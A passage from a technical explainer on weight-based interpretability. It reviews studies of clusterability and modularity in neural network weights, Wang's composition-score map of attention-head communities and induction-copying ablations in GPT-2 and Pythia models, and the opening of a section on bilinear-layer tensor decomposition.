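The fully connected networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and were trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Some were also pruned, with 90% of their weights gradually removed during further training. The researchers also varied the method used to prevent overfitting. Dropout switches off random neurons during training. L1 and L2 penalties discourage large weights by adding the sum of the weights' absolute values or squares, respectively, to the training loss. The researchers repeated the experiment with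 small convolutional networks and with VGG, a larger convolutional design that they trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The table shows some of the results, with each row averaged over five networks.

| Network | Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
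| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning and L2 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Pruning and L1 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | L2 | 8.05 | 10.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | Pruning and L2 | 10.75 | 9.76 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Pruning and dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

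Fully connected networks without L1 or L2 penalties were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies. But with pruning and dropout, about 70% of a typical cluster's edge strength was in connections to neurons outside it, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, describes the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

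Most of the CIFAR-10 networks failed the test. Only one of the 25 unpruned networks did better than all its shuffled copies. Pruning, which unlike dropout is not standard practice, helped only the networks that also used dropout.

L1 and L2 penalties had irregular effects. Before pruning, small convolutional networks trained with an L2 penalty were much more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but after pruning they were less clusterable. Some fully connected networks trained with L2 had an n-cut near zero because a few small groups of neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest. Filan and colleagues retrained these networks until the n-cut was well above zero. The very low scores of the shuffled L1 networks may have a similar cause. If shuffling detaches a few small groups, it lowers the n-cut without dividing most of the network, so these comparisons provide little evidence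 for or against modularity.

The researchers also tested six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies of itself, which is strong evidence of a real but small difference. VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80, against an average of 8.21 for its copies, and ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13, against 4.19. So in ResNet-50, about 34.4% of a cluster's edge strength leads out of it, compared with 34.9% after shuffling.

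The results also depend on the number of clusters. With 4, 7 or 10 clusters, results for pruned fully connected networks resembled those with 12, but with two clusters, none of the 40 networks was significantly more clusterable than its copies. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their results hold as long as the number of clusters isn't too small.

A likely reason for the failure is that splitting a layered network between adjacent layers gives the lowest n-cut. Shuffling weights within a layer doesn't change the n-cut of such a split. If all the weights had the same size, splitting between the first and second hidden layers would give an n-cut of 0.34, close to the networks' 0.31 to 0.33. The best two-way split therefore probably separates early layers from late ones rather than groups of neurons with different functions.

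### Why training produces clusters

Clusters might form because different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, Filan and colleagues squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version of the task, the network had to output the last digit of their sum, which it could do by processing the two halves separately and combining the results near the end. In the other version, both halves showed the same digit, and the network only had to identify it.

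After pruning, the networks that added digits had an n-cut 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies, compared with 0.11 for the networks that named digits, which supports the idea. With clothing instead of digits, the two gaps were much closer to each other, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the networks that added had the higher n-cut in absolute terms.

Another experiment gave evidence against the related idea that different regions specialise in different kinds of input. The researchers mixed MNIST with images of vertical lines, which the network had to count. If separate regions had handled lines and digits, the mixture should have produced a lower n-cut than either dataset alone. For networks without dropout, the mixture's n-cut was 7.96 to 8.26, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

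Networks can also become clusterable without learning anything meaningful. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. With 3,000 images, the networks without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut, 8.75, was slightly lower than that of the equivalent digit classifiers. So clusters seem to come from learning rather than from the training procedure alone, even when the network only memorises arbitrary labels.

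Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, offer a less interesting explanation for the effect of dropout. They trained 249 usable networks on MNIST and grouped neurons that responded to similar inputs or had similar effects on the output. Dropout made the groups much more distinct, contrary to their expectation, because neurons within a group became near-copies of one another, which protects the network when dropout switches one of them off. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes weights more clusterable, in which case some of the clusters in the weights are groups of redundant neurons.

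### Testing whether clusters have functions

A low n-cut doesn't show what a cluster does. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared clusters with random groups of neurons. It also built a second kind of graph, in which the edge between two neurons is weighted by the squared rank correlation of their activations on a set of images, and used the same tests to compare weight-based and activation-based clusters from the same networks.

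Since neurons in different layers tend to do different things, they split each cluster by layer and compared each part with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. There were two main tests:

- **Ablation.** They removed the group and measured the drop in accuracy. A large drop means that the group is important. They also checked whether the drop was concentrated in particular classes.
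- **Visualisation.** They used gradients to construct an image that activates the group as strongly as possible. A high score means that one image can strongly activate the whole group, which suggests that its neurons respond to related features.

They then combined the results for all the clusters in a network into a Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of clusters after splitting by layer, and pᵢ is cluster i's rank against its 19 random groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. A cluster that ranks ahead of all 19 has p = 0.025 and contributes 3.69 to the sum, while one that ranks behind all 19 has p = 0.975 and contributes 0.03. Clusters no better than random groups would give an average of about 0.98.

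The statistic gives much more weight to successes than to failures. If half the clusters beat every random group and the other half lost to every one, the statistic would be 1.86, even though clusters would be no better than random groups overall. A high value means a method finds unusually many good clusters, but it is little evidence about the quality of a typical one.

The table gives the statistic for clusters found by dividing the whole network at once. Dashes mark tests for which Hod and colleagues report no result.

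| Network | Accuracy drop, weight-based | Accuracy drop, activation-based | Visualisation, weight-based | Visualisation, activation-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.46 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.46 | 2.34 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.89 | 1.72 | 1.82 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | – | – | 1.91 | 1.87 |
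| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 1.30 | – | – |

Hod and colleagues conclude that neither kind of graph is clearly better. They found this somewhat surprising, because the weight-based graph contains no information about how the network behaves when it runs. Weight-based clusters did better on accuracy in four of the five networks, though sometimes only slightly.

On CIFAR-10, however, activation-based clusters scored much higher than weight-based clusters in the visualisation test. The gap was even larger when the researchers clustered each layer separately, with scores of 2.67 for activations and 1.00 for weights, which is about chance. The test probably favours activation-based clusters, because neurons whose activations are correlated should be easier to activate with a single image.

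The comparison can't show which kind of cluster would hold up better on unfamiliar inputs, because the activation graphs and the accuracy measurements used different images from the same datasets.

Hod and colleagues also compared the effect of removing a typical cluster with the average effect of removing a random group. They clustered each of five networks in four ways, using either weights or activations and dividing either the whole network or each layer separately. The typical cluster was clearly more important than a random group in only five of these 20 cases, four of them for VGG-16. For weight-based clusters on CIFAR-10, the typical cluster was clearly *less* important, even though the Fisher statistic was 1.50. Clustering may therefore help pick out groups to investigate, but most of the groups may not be worth investigating.

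The clusters generally weren't specific to classes either. Removing a cluster usually didn't affect the classes much more unevenly than removing a random group of neurons did. The main exception was again CIFAR-10, where some weight-based clusters were unusually class-specific, though the typical one wasn't.

The clearest example of a cluster's function came from the task of adding two digits. Hod and colleagues clustered the neurons in the first layer and visualised which pixels correlated with each cluster's activations. Nearly all the clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and random groups of neurons did so much less. This would be expected if the network processed the halves separately, but the researchers had designed the task to have two separable parts.

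Near-copies of neurons could also make a cluster look important. If a cluster contains every copy of a neuron, removing the cluster leaves no replacement, while removing a random group usually leaves some copies. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't the only explanation, partly because activation-based clustering should be better at finding copies but didn't produce reliably better clusters. They also trained CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or an L2 penalty, which should contain fewer copies. The Fisher statistic for accuracy rose slightly for activation-based clusters, from 1.40 to 1.48, but fell from 1.50 to 1.27 for weight-based ones. The typical weight-based cluster became about as important as a random group, or slightly more so. Redundancy may therefore explain part of the weight-based result.

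It isn't obvious what should count as a functional group, even when activations are available. Lange and colleagues found little agreement between clustering neurons by the inputs they respond to and clustering them by how they affect the output. Filan's graph uses both incoming and outgoing weights, so its clusters may mix these two kinds of similarity.

### Signs and scales

The graph discards the signs of the weights. Suppose one neuron has input weights (1, 1) and another has (1, −1). Their edges in the graph are identical, but the first neuron adds its inputs and the second subtracts them. An input of (1, 1) therefore gives 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Ignoring signs is reasonable if the aim is only to find neurons that affect each other directly, since a strong negative weight is still a strong connection. Over several layers, though, a positive and a negative path can cancel,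 leaving one neuron with no net effect on another even though the graph shows them as closely connected. Hod and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores signs. The activation-based graph also loses them, because it uses squared correlations.

Rescaling ReLU neurons causes a more serious problem, because it changes the graph but not the function the network computes. Suppose the chain a–b–c–d is a tiny ReLU network with input a and output d. Dividing b's input weight by ten and multiplying its output weight by ten changes the edge weights from 1, 0.1 and 1 to 0.1, 1 and 1. The n-cut of the split between ab and cd rises from 0.095 to 1.17, and the best split now separates a from the other three nodes.

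Filan and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. In one experiment, they trained networks with an added penalty that encourages clusters, and training could have lowered this penalty just by rescaling neurons. To prevent this, after each training step they rescaled every hidden neuron so that the vector of its input weights and bias had length √2, and scaled its output weights inversely so that the network still computed the same function. They used this normalisation only with the clustering penalty. Their main results for fully connected networks come from graphs of the trained weights without it.

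The scale of the weights could also affect the comparison with shuffled copies. If training gives some neurons in a layer much larger weights than others, shuffling spreads those large weights more evenly across the layer. A trained network can then differ from its copies in how large each neuron's weights are, as well as in how the neurons are grouped. A stricter control would keep each neuron's total weight roughly the same.

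Normalisation makes the graph independent of rescaling, but the choice to normalise input weights rather than output weights is arbitrary. With no biases, both versions of the chain get edges of about 1.41, 1.41 and 0.05, so the weak link is now between c and d. Normalising output weights would put it somewhere else. The chain's function depends only on the product of its three weights, so no link is inherently the weak one. The problem is less severe in a real network, where a neuron has many inputs and rescaling doesn't change their relative sizes.

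*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) also scales each neuron's input weights to the same length before clustering, but still takes absolute values. Wang's clustering of GPT-2's attention heads avoids the scaling problem because it uses composition scores.

### Later tests and larger models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) came closest to a replication in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They adapted Filan's method to cluster one layer at a time, and measured the share of squared weights that fall inside clusters. With two clusters in a CIFAR-10 network, this share was 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They found something similar in Pythia-70m, a small language model, and describe the clusters in ordinary networks as highly enmeshed. This is consistent with the results of Filan and colleagues,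 whose networks beat their shuffled copies by small margins, but it suggests that the clusters are too entangled to study separately.

Training networks to have cleaner clusters doesn't seem to give the clusters clearer functions. Golechha and colleagues at first reported that clusters in such networks specialised in particular classes, but in a revised abstract they say that these networks show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones, though the networks do form smaller circuits. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, also find that forcing weights into clusters doesn't produce specialised modules, and that it reduces accuracy. They had more success with groups of neurons that compete to process each input. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, related classes went to the same group about three times as often as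 chance would predict.

*MoEfication* (2021) divides the neurons in a transformer's MLP layer either by the similarity of their input weights or by how often they are active together. In *Modularity in Transformers* (2024), Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman applied the weight-based method to an image transformer and to Mistral 7B, a language model. They compared the clusters with neurons that were especially active on particular subjects or classes. The clusters matched these neurons better in early and late layers than in middle layers.

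Any graph with neurons as nodes will miss groups defined by directions in activation space rather than by individual neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show this in recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. They tried to divide a network into two parts so that removing either part would impair one task and spare the other. In networks with the smooth nonlinearity tanh, no division into sets of neurons achieved this well. Dividing the activation space into two subspaces worked much better, even though both were spread over the same neurons. They had to train this division on data from the tasks, so it isn't a weight-based alternative to Filan's method.

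Some groups of neurons have clear functions, even in a large language model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and used activations and gradients to estimate which neurons contributed most to each prediction. They connected neurons that contributed to the same predictions unusually often, then clustered the resulting graph.

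One cluster includes six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing these six changed the probability of the model's preferred next token by 0.42 on average. Removing the other 86,000 or so neurons in those layers, except four that are important on many prompts, changed it by only 0.08.

The graph's nodes are neurons, as in Filan's, but its edges come from data. For 10.3% of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a cluster that could account for the contribution of at least one layer. They suggest that many of the other prompts may involve computations that don't depend on a small number of neurons.

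## A map of all connections in a transformer

In an image classifier, each weight between two neurons can serve as a link in a graph. Most parts of a transformer have no weight between them because they exchange information through the residual stream, so a graph of a transformer needs another measure of connection. Merullo and colleagues had applied one such measure, the composition score, to a few heads in GPT-2. Wang's communication map uses it for every pair of parts in which one could affect the other, and requires neither a task nor a known head to start from.

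### Every writer and every reader

The score compares two matrices, one for what the earlier part writes to the stream and one for what the later part reads from it. The formula also works for parts that aren't heads. For two neurons, the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction. The embedding matrices only write, and the unembedding matrix only reads. There are 18 types of connection if key, query and value composition are counted separately.

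GPT-2 small has about 633 million candidate pairs, nearly all of them between neurons, and Pythia-6.9B has 134 billion. For each pair of heads, Wang rearranges the calculation so that nearly all of it happens in the heads' 64-dimensional inner spaces, which gives exactly the same scores as multiplying the full 768-by-768 matrices. On one consumer graphics card, computing the map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B, the largest of the seven models.

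The query and key scores are less complete for the Pythia models, which use rotary position encoding. These scores come from the query-key product without the rotation, which is exact only when a token attends to itself.

### What unrelated parts would score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated parts would get. Let pₖ be the share of the reader's total squared singular values that belongs to its direction k, and let qₗ be the same for the writer's direction l. The squared score is then

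C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

where θₖₗ is the angle between the two directions. Now suppose that the reader's directions point at random. A random direction of length one in a d-dimensional space has d squared coordinates, which add up to 1, so each of them averages 1/d. Its squared cosine with any fixed direction has the same average. Because the shares p and q each add up to one, C² is a weighted average of these squared cosines, and its expected value is exactly 1/d for any singular values. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, this corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

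The singular values do affect how widely C² varies around this average:

Var(C²) = 2(Σpₖ² − 1/d)(Σqₗ² − 1/d) / ((d − 1)(d + 2))

Wang uses this to calculate a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a pair differs from chance:

z = (C² − 1/d) / √Var(C²)

For two heads that each have 64 equal singular values, the standard deviation of C² is only 2% of its average. If the heads share exactly one direction, their score rises only from 0.036 to 0.039, but that gives a z of nearly 8. C² varies somewhat more for real heads, which have unequal singular values. The link from head 4.7 to head 8.10 has a score of only about 0.043 but a z of 15.7.

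### Pairs above and below chance

In a randomly initialised GPT-2, about 2% of head pairs are more than two standard deviations above chance and 2% are more than two below. After training, most pairs are outside this range:

| Type of composition | GPT-2 small, above | GPT-2 small, below | Pythia-6.9B, above | Pythia-6.9B, below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% | 34% | 84% | 4% |
| Query | 61% | 27% | 50% | 10% |
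| Value | 25% | 65% | 31% | 50% |

Wang calls the pairs above chance "super-coupled" and the pairs below it "avoidant". An avoidant pair's directions are closer to perpendicular than random directions would be, so the later head picks up unusually little of what the earlier head writes.

Avoidant pairs appear later in training than super-coupled ones. At step 1,000 of Pythia-160m's training, 61% of pairs were above chance for key composition and almost none were below. The avoidant share for value composition rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end of training. Wang calls it an open question why value composition has more avoidant pairs than super-coupled ones.

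Random directions are a very weak baseline, though, because a trained model uses some directions of the residual stream much more than others. Two heads that both use these common directions will score above chance even if they have no specific connection. The census shows that training arranges the heads' directions systematically, but it doesn't show that most pairs of heads work together.

The results for neurons are more striking. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs of neurons have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, while about 14 would be expected by chance. In 2,066 of these pairs, it is at least 0.5. When Wang ran the model on ordinary text, the activations of these strongest pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is some evidence that the model uses these connections, but there is no such evidence for most of the map. Wang stresses that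 the map shows which parts *could* exchange information, and some strong connections in trained networks go unused.

### Selecting the links

If every pair with a z of at least 2 counted as a link, nearly half of all head pairs in GPT-2 would be linked. Wang therefore uses a second baseline to choose links, which compares each pair with similar pairs in the same trained model:

1. Group the head pairs by type of composition and by the number of layers between the two heads.
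2. Find the median score in each group, and estimate the spread from the typical distance to the median.
3. Express each pair's score as a number of these spreads above the median, and convert it to a p-value as if ordinary pairs followed a bell curve.
4. Select pairs with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to at most 5% of the selection.

The median matters because a few very strong links would distort the mean and standard deviation. When Wang tried those instead, 61% of the links disappeared. With the median, 1,051 of GPT-2's 28,512 candidates count as links.

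In the 5% figure, a "false positive" is a pair whose score is ordinary for its group, whether or not the model uses that pair. If ordinary scores have a longer upper tail than a bell curve, the procedure will select too many of them.

Using a separate baseline for each distance also complicates Wang's conclusion that communication is long-range. Wang bases this on the share of head pairs that have a link, which is about 6% for adjacent layers and 12 to 14% for layers ten or eleven apart. But each pair only has to stand out from other pairs the same distance apart, so a pair ten layers apart could qualify with a lower score than an adjacent pair that didn't.

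### Communities of heads

Wang then looked for groups in the graph with the Louvain method, which Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*. Unlike spectral clustering as Filan and colleagues used it, the Louvain method doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. It starts with every node in its own group and moves single nodes into neighbouring groups as long as this improves the division. It then treats each group as one node and repeats the process.

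The method judges a division by its modularity, which compares the links inside groups with what one would expect if links formed at random:

Q = (1/2W) Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2W) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of node i's links, and W is the total strength of all links in the graph. δ is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. In the chain a–b–c–d with link strengths of 1, 0.1 and 1, W is 2.1. Splitting the chain into ab and cd puts 1/2.1, or 47.6%, of the link strength inside each group. Each group also has half of all the link ends, so we would expect 25% inside it by chance. The modularity is 2 × (0.476 − 0.25), or about 0.45.

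In the graph of GPT-2's heads, each link between two heads has a strength of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how many types of composition connect them. The main connected part has 133 of the 144 heads and 717 links. The Louvain method divides it into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. The division has a modularity of 0.283.

This modularity is too low to show that the communities are real. According to *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, which introduced the measure, networks with strong communities typically have values between 0.3 and 0.7. Random graphs can also score surprisingly high, because there are so many ways to divide them that some will look good by luck. Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, give a formula for the best modularity to expect from a random graph with N nodes in which a share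 p of all possible links exists:

Q ≈ 0.97 √((1 − p)/(pN))

For 133 nodes and 717 links, p is about 0.082 and the formula gives 0.28, almost exactly the value for GPT-2. A different approximation, by Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, gives 0.27.

These formulas are only a rough guide here because they assume that all links are equally strong, that nodes have similar numbers of links, and that any two nodes can be linked. In this graph, heads in the same layer can't be linked. A better test would shuffle the links of the actual graph while keeping each head's number of links the same, then run the same algorithm on the result. Wang reports no such comparison.

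Other results support the communities better than their modularity does. The communities stay fairly similar across different random seeds for the Louvain method, and all five of GPT-2's strongest induction heads are in the same community every time. If the five heads were spread at random over the 133, they would all end up together about once in 440 tries. Two of the three mover heads from the Mary-and-John task are also in this community.

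### Freezing the induction community

Induction heads rely on previous-token heads, which mark each position with the token that came before it. An induction head attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token at that position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication in which Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this account in two-layer models. Replacing the previous-token head's attention scores with a rule that always attends to the previous token preserved 99% of the head's contribution. A simple rule for the induction head preserved about 65%.

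Wang tested copying by freezing the community's thirty heads. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token, is normally 12.6 nats (units of natural logarithm) on a block of random tokens and 0.2 on an exact copy that follows it. With the heads frozen, the loss was 12.4 on the first block and 11.8 on the copy, so the copy was almost as hard to predict as the original. The loss on ordinary text rose by only 0.51 nats.

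The table shows how much of the copying ability disappeared when Wang froze different parts of the community. The last two columns are for five random groups with the same number of heads in each layer.

| Heads frozen | Number | Copying lost | Random groups, median | Random groups, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
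| All others | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Head 4.11 and all others | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The comparison between 94.7% and 1.9% overstates the map's value, because Wang chose this community for its already known function and the random groups contained none of the induction heads. Five heads that can be found by running the model account for 60.8% on their own. Only what the other 25 heads add can be credited to the map.

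The other 24 heads seem to add something. Freezing head 4.11 alone has almost no effect, and freezing the other 24 has less effect than freezing one of the random groups did, but freezing all 25 removes most of the copying. Some of the 24 can probably do head 4.11's job when it is frozen. Singh and colleagues found similar redundancy in their small model, where the strongest induction head alone reached 98% accuracy on the task, and the other heads together did about as well without it.

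Two further controls would show how much the map contributed. The first would freeze the six known heads together with 24 random ones. If this also removed about 95% of the copying, the rest of the community would be irrelevant. The second would freeze the thirty heads that behave most like induction or previous-token heads on test inputs, to test whether an equally good group could have been found from activations. Xu's *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) selects candidate groups of heads that are active together, and also tests them against random groups of the same size. Running both methods on one model would compare them directly.

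Even a perfect result wouldn't show that the community is the whole induction circuit, because a group of heads can be necessary for copying and still leave out part of the mechanism. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes two groups of heads in Pythia 1B that have no heads in common. One group does the copying and the other supplies information about previous tokens, and removing either one brings copying close to zero.

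To test the scores more directly, Wang ranked GPT-2's neurons by how strongly their write directions match what the five induction heads read. Freezing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, removed 19.5% of the copying, compared with a median of 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers. In Pythia-160m the figures were 37.1% and 5.1%. The induction heads were identified from behaviour, but the ranking came from the weights, and it clearly picked out neurons that matter for copying. Freezing only the top 100 removed less than 1% in either model, so the contribution is spread across many neurons, each with a small effect.

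### The same test in other models

Wang repeated the ablation in five more models, each time choosing the community with most of the five strongest induction heads. Values above 100% mean the model predicted the copy worse than it predicted the original block.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads frozen | Community frozen | Random heads, same layers | Random heads, any layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
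| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

GPT-2 medium gives the most convincing result. Its five strongest induction heads hardly matter by themselves because other heads compensate for them, and most of those other heads must be in the community. The community is only an eighth of the model, and both kinds of random group had little effect. However, some of the extra heads could be the sixth, seventh and eighth strongest induction heads, which a longer list based on behaviour would also include.

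The result for GPT-Neo is almost uninformative, since freezing random heads did nearly as much damage. In GPT-2 large, freezing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so it impaired much more than the model's ability to copy.

Pythia-2.8B is harder to judge. Its community is so large that the random groups with matching layers had to include 222 of its heads, and freezing these groups removed 90.5% of the copying. But freezing 443 of the 581 heads *outside* the community removed only 2.9%. The map seems to separate heads that matter for copying from heads that don't, but a group with 43% of a model's heads is too large to explain how the model copies.

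Wang couldn't run this test on Pythia-6.9B because the model didn't fit in memory. Wang also tested only one ability, copying. The functions of the remaining communities are unknown.

### Deleting two directions

The map can also show which directions of the residual stream the whole model uses most. Wang scored directions against the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, plus the embedding and unembedding matrices, and kept the ten with the highest totals. Wang reasoned that copying depends on position, and so chose the two of these ten that matched the positional embeddings most closely relative to the token embeddings, and removed both from the stream at every layer.

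The table compares this with deleting the two directions along which the model's activations vary most. The second number in each cell is the increase in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Directions from the map | Directions from activations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 1.3%, +0.1 |
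| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 0.1%, 0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 0.2%, 0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 0.2%, 0.0 |

Deleting the two directions removed between 82 and 96% of copying, but in the Pythia models it also ruined nearly everything else. The increase of 8 nats in their loss makes the correct token about 3,000 times less likely. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of 10.8 nats, so these models had little ability left to predict text at all. Their failure to copy therefore doesn't show that the two directions have any special connection to copying.

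The damage was more selective in the GPT-2 models, where the map's directions raised the loss on text much less than the activation-based ones did. But even in GPT-2 small, the increase was three times as large as the increase from freezing the induction community.

Only the GPT-2 results come entirely from weights. Pythia models have no positional embeddings, so Wang estimated a substitute by running the models on sequences of random tokens and averaging the residual stream at each position. This step made a large difference. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions with the highest totals, without considering position, removed only 46% of the copying.

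### Why a noisy score can still be useful

The map works even though it uses whole-head composition scores, which Merullo and colleagues found "largely noisy and uninterpretable".

The scores have no measurement error, since anyone who computes them from the same weights will get the same numbers. The "noise" consists of overlaps between heads that are real but unrelated to the task under study. These overlaps are a serious problem when searching for one particular link, but they matter less when finding communities, because a head's community depends on its links to many other heads, and a few irrelevant links won't usually change it. Comparing pairs of heads only with other pairs of the same type and distance also helps.

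Copying is also a favourable test, because the link between head 4.11 and the induction heads seems to be broad, and whole-head scores detect broad links well. The map will probably miss many links that use only one or two directions.

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira see a different weakness in the composition score. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, they argue that it depends too much on the directions with the largest singular values. If a head writes two directions with singular values of 10 and 1, the first makes up 99% of the total squared weight and the second hardly affects the score. Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores singular values and measures only how much two heads' subspaces overlap:

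PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θₘ

The angles come from pairing directions in the two m-dimensional subspaces, starting with the closest pair. If the subspaces share three directions and are otherwise at right angles, PK is 3.

To compare the measures, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked GPT-2's head pairs by each one and checked how early the 36 heads with known roles appeared. Most of these roles come from the Mary-and-John task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the projection kernel averaged 0.395. The composition score averaged 0.265, barely better than the roughly 0.25 a random ranking would get, because a quarter of all heads have known roles. The projection kernel also did better in two other small language models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. For value composition in GPT-2, though, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity scored higher than both.

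This test checks whether the top-ranked heads have known roles, not whether the two heads in a pair interact. It also counts a real link as a mistake if nobody has studied the heads involved, as Yamagiwa and colleagues partly acknowledge.

Ignoring singular values doesn't solve the problem of narrow links. Two unrelated heads in GPT-2 small have an average PK of 64²/768, or about 5.3, and sharing one direction exactly raises this only to about 6.2. PK also gives full weight to directions that a head barely uses. This may be better or worse than favouring large singular values, depending on what the stream contains, which neither measure takes into account.

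In many recent models, including Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, several heads share the same key and value weights. When Yamagiwa and colleagues searched that model for heads with unusually many strong links, this sharing produced many tied scores. They warn that their approach may not apply directly to such models.

Yamagiwa and colleagues' most interesting result came from looking at the strongest links without a task in mind. In GPT-2 small, many earlier heads write to directions that head 4.7 reads, and many later heads read the directions it writes. They guessed that a head with this pattern might attend to its own position and pass on the information there. They ran the model and found that head 4.7 does mostly attend to its own position. Its contribution is still unclear, because the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next even without a head.

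## Tensor decomposition of bilinear layers

The links in Wang's map connect what one part writes to what a later part reads. They leave out the step inside each neuron between reading and writing, because that step is nonlinear. SVD can't decompose that step either, because it only works on matrices. Suppose a later neuron adds the two outputs of the small ReLU layer from earlier, whose weight matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The sum is 3x₁ + 3x₂ when both outputs are positive but 2x₁ + x₂ when only the first is, so no single matrix computes it for all inputs.

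Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model with a different kind of layer. A bilinear layer multiplies its input x by two matrices, W and V, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

An output matrix P maps these products to the layer's output. The MLPs of most current language models differ mainly in that one of the two results passes through a smooth nonlinearity before the multiplication. Without that nonlinearity, the weights can be combined into a single tensor that describes the layer exactly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this tensor to analyse image classifiers and language models.

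### From a layer to a tensor

A tensor is a block of numbers with any number of indices. A matrix has two, and a bilinear layer needs three. One neuron with the rows w and v computes (w·x)(v·x), which is the sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs. Adding up the neurons according to the output matrix gives

yₖ = Σᵢⱼ Bₖᵢⱼ xᵢxⱼ, where Bₖᵢⱼ = Σₕ Pₖₕ Wₕᵢ Vₕⱼ

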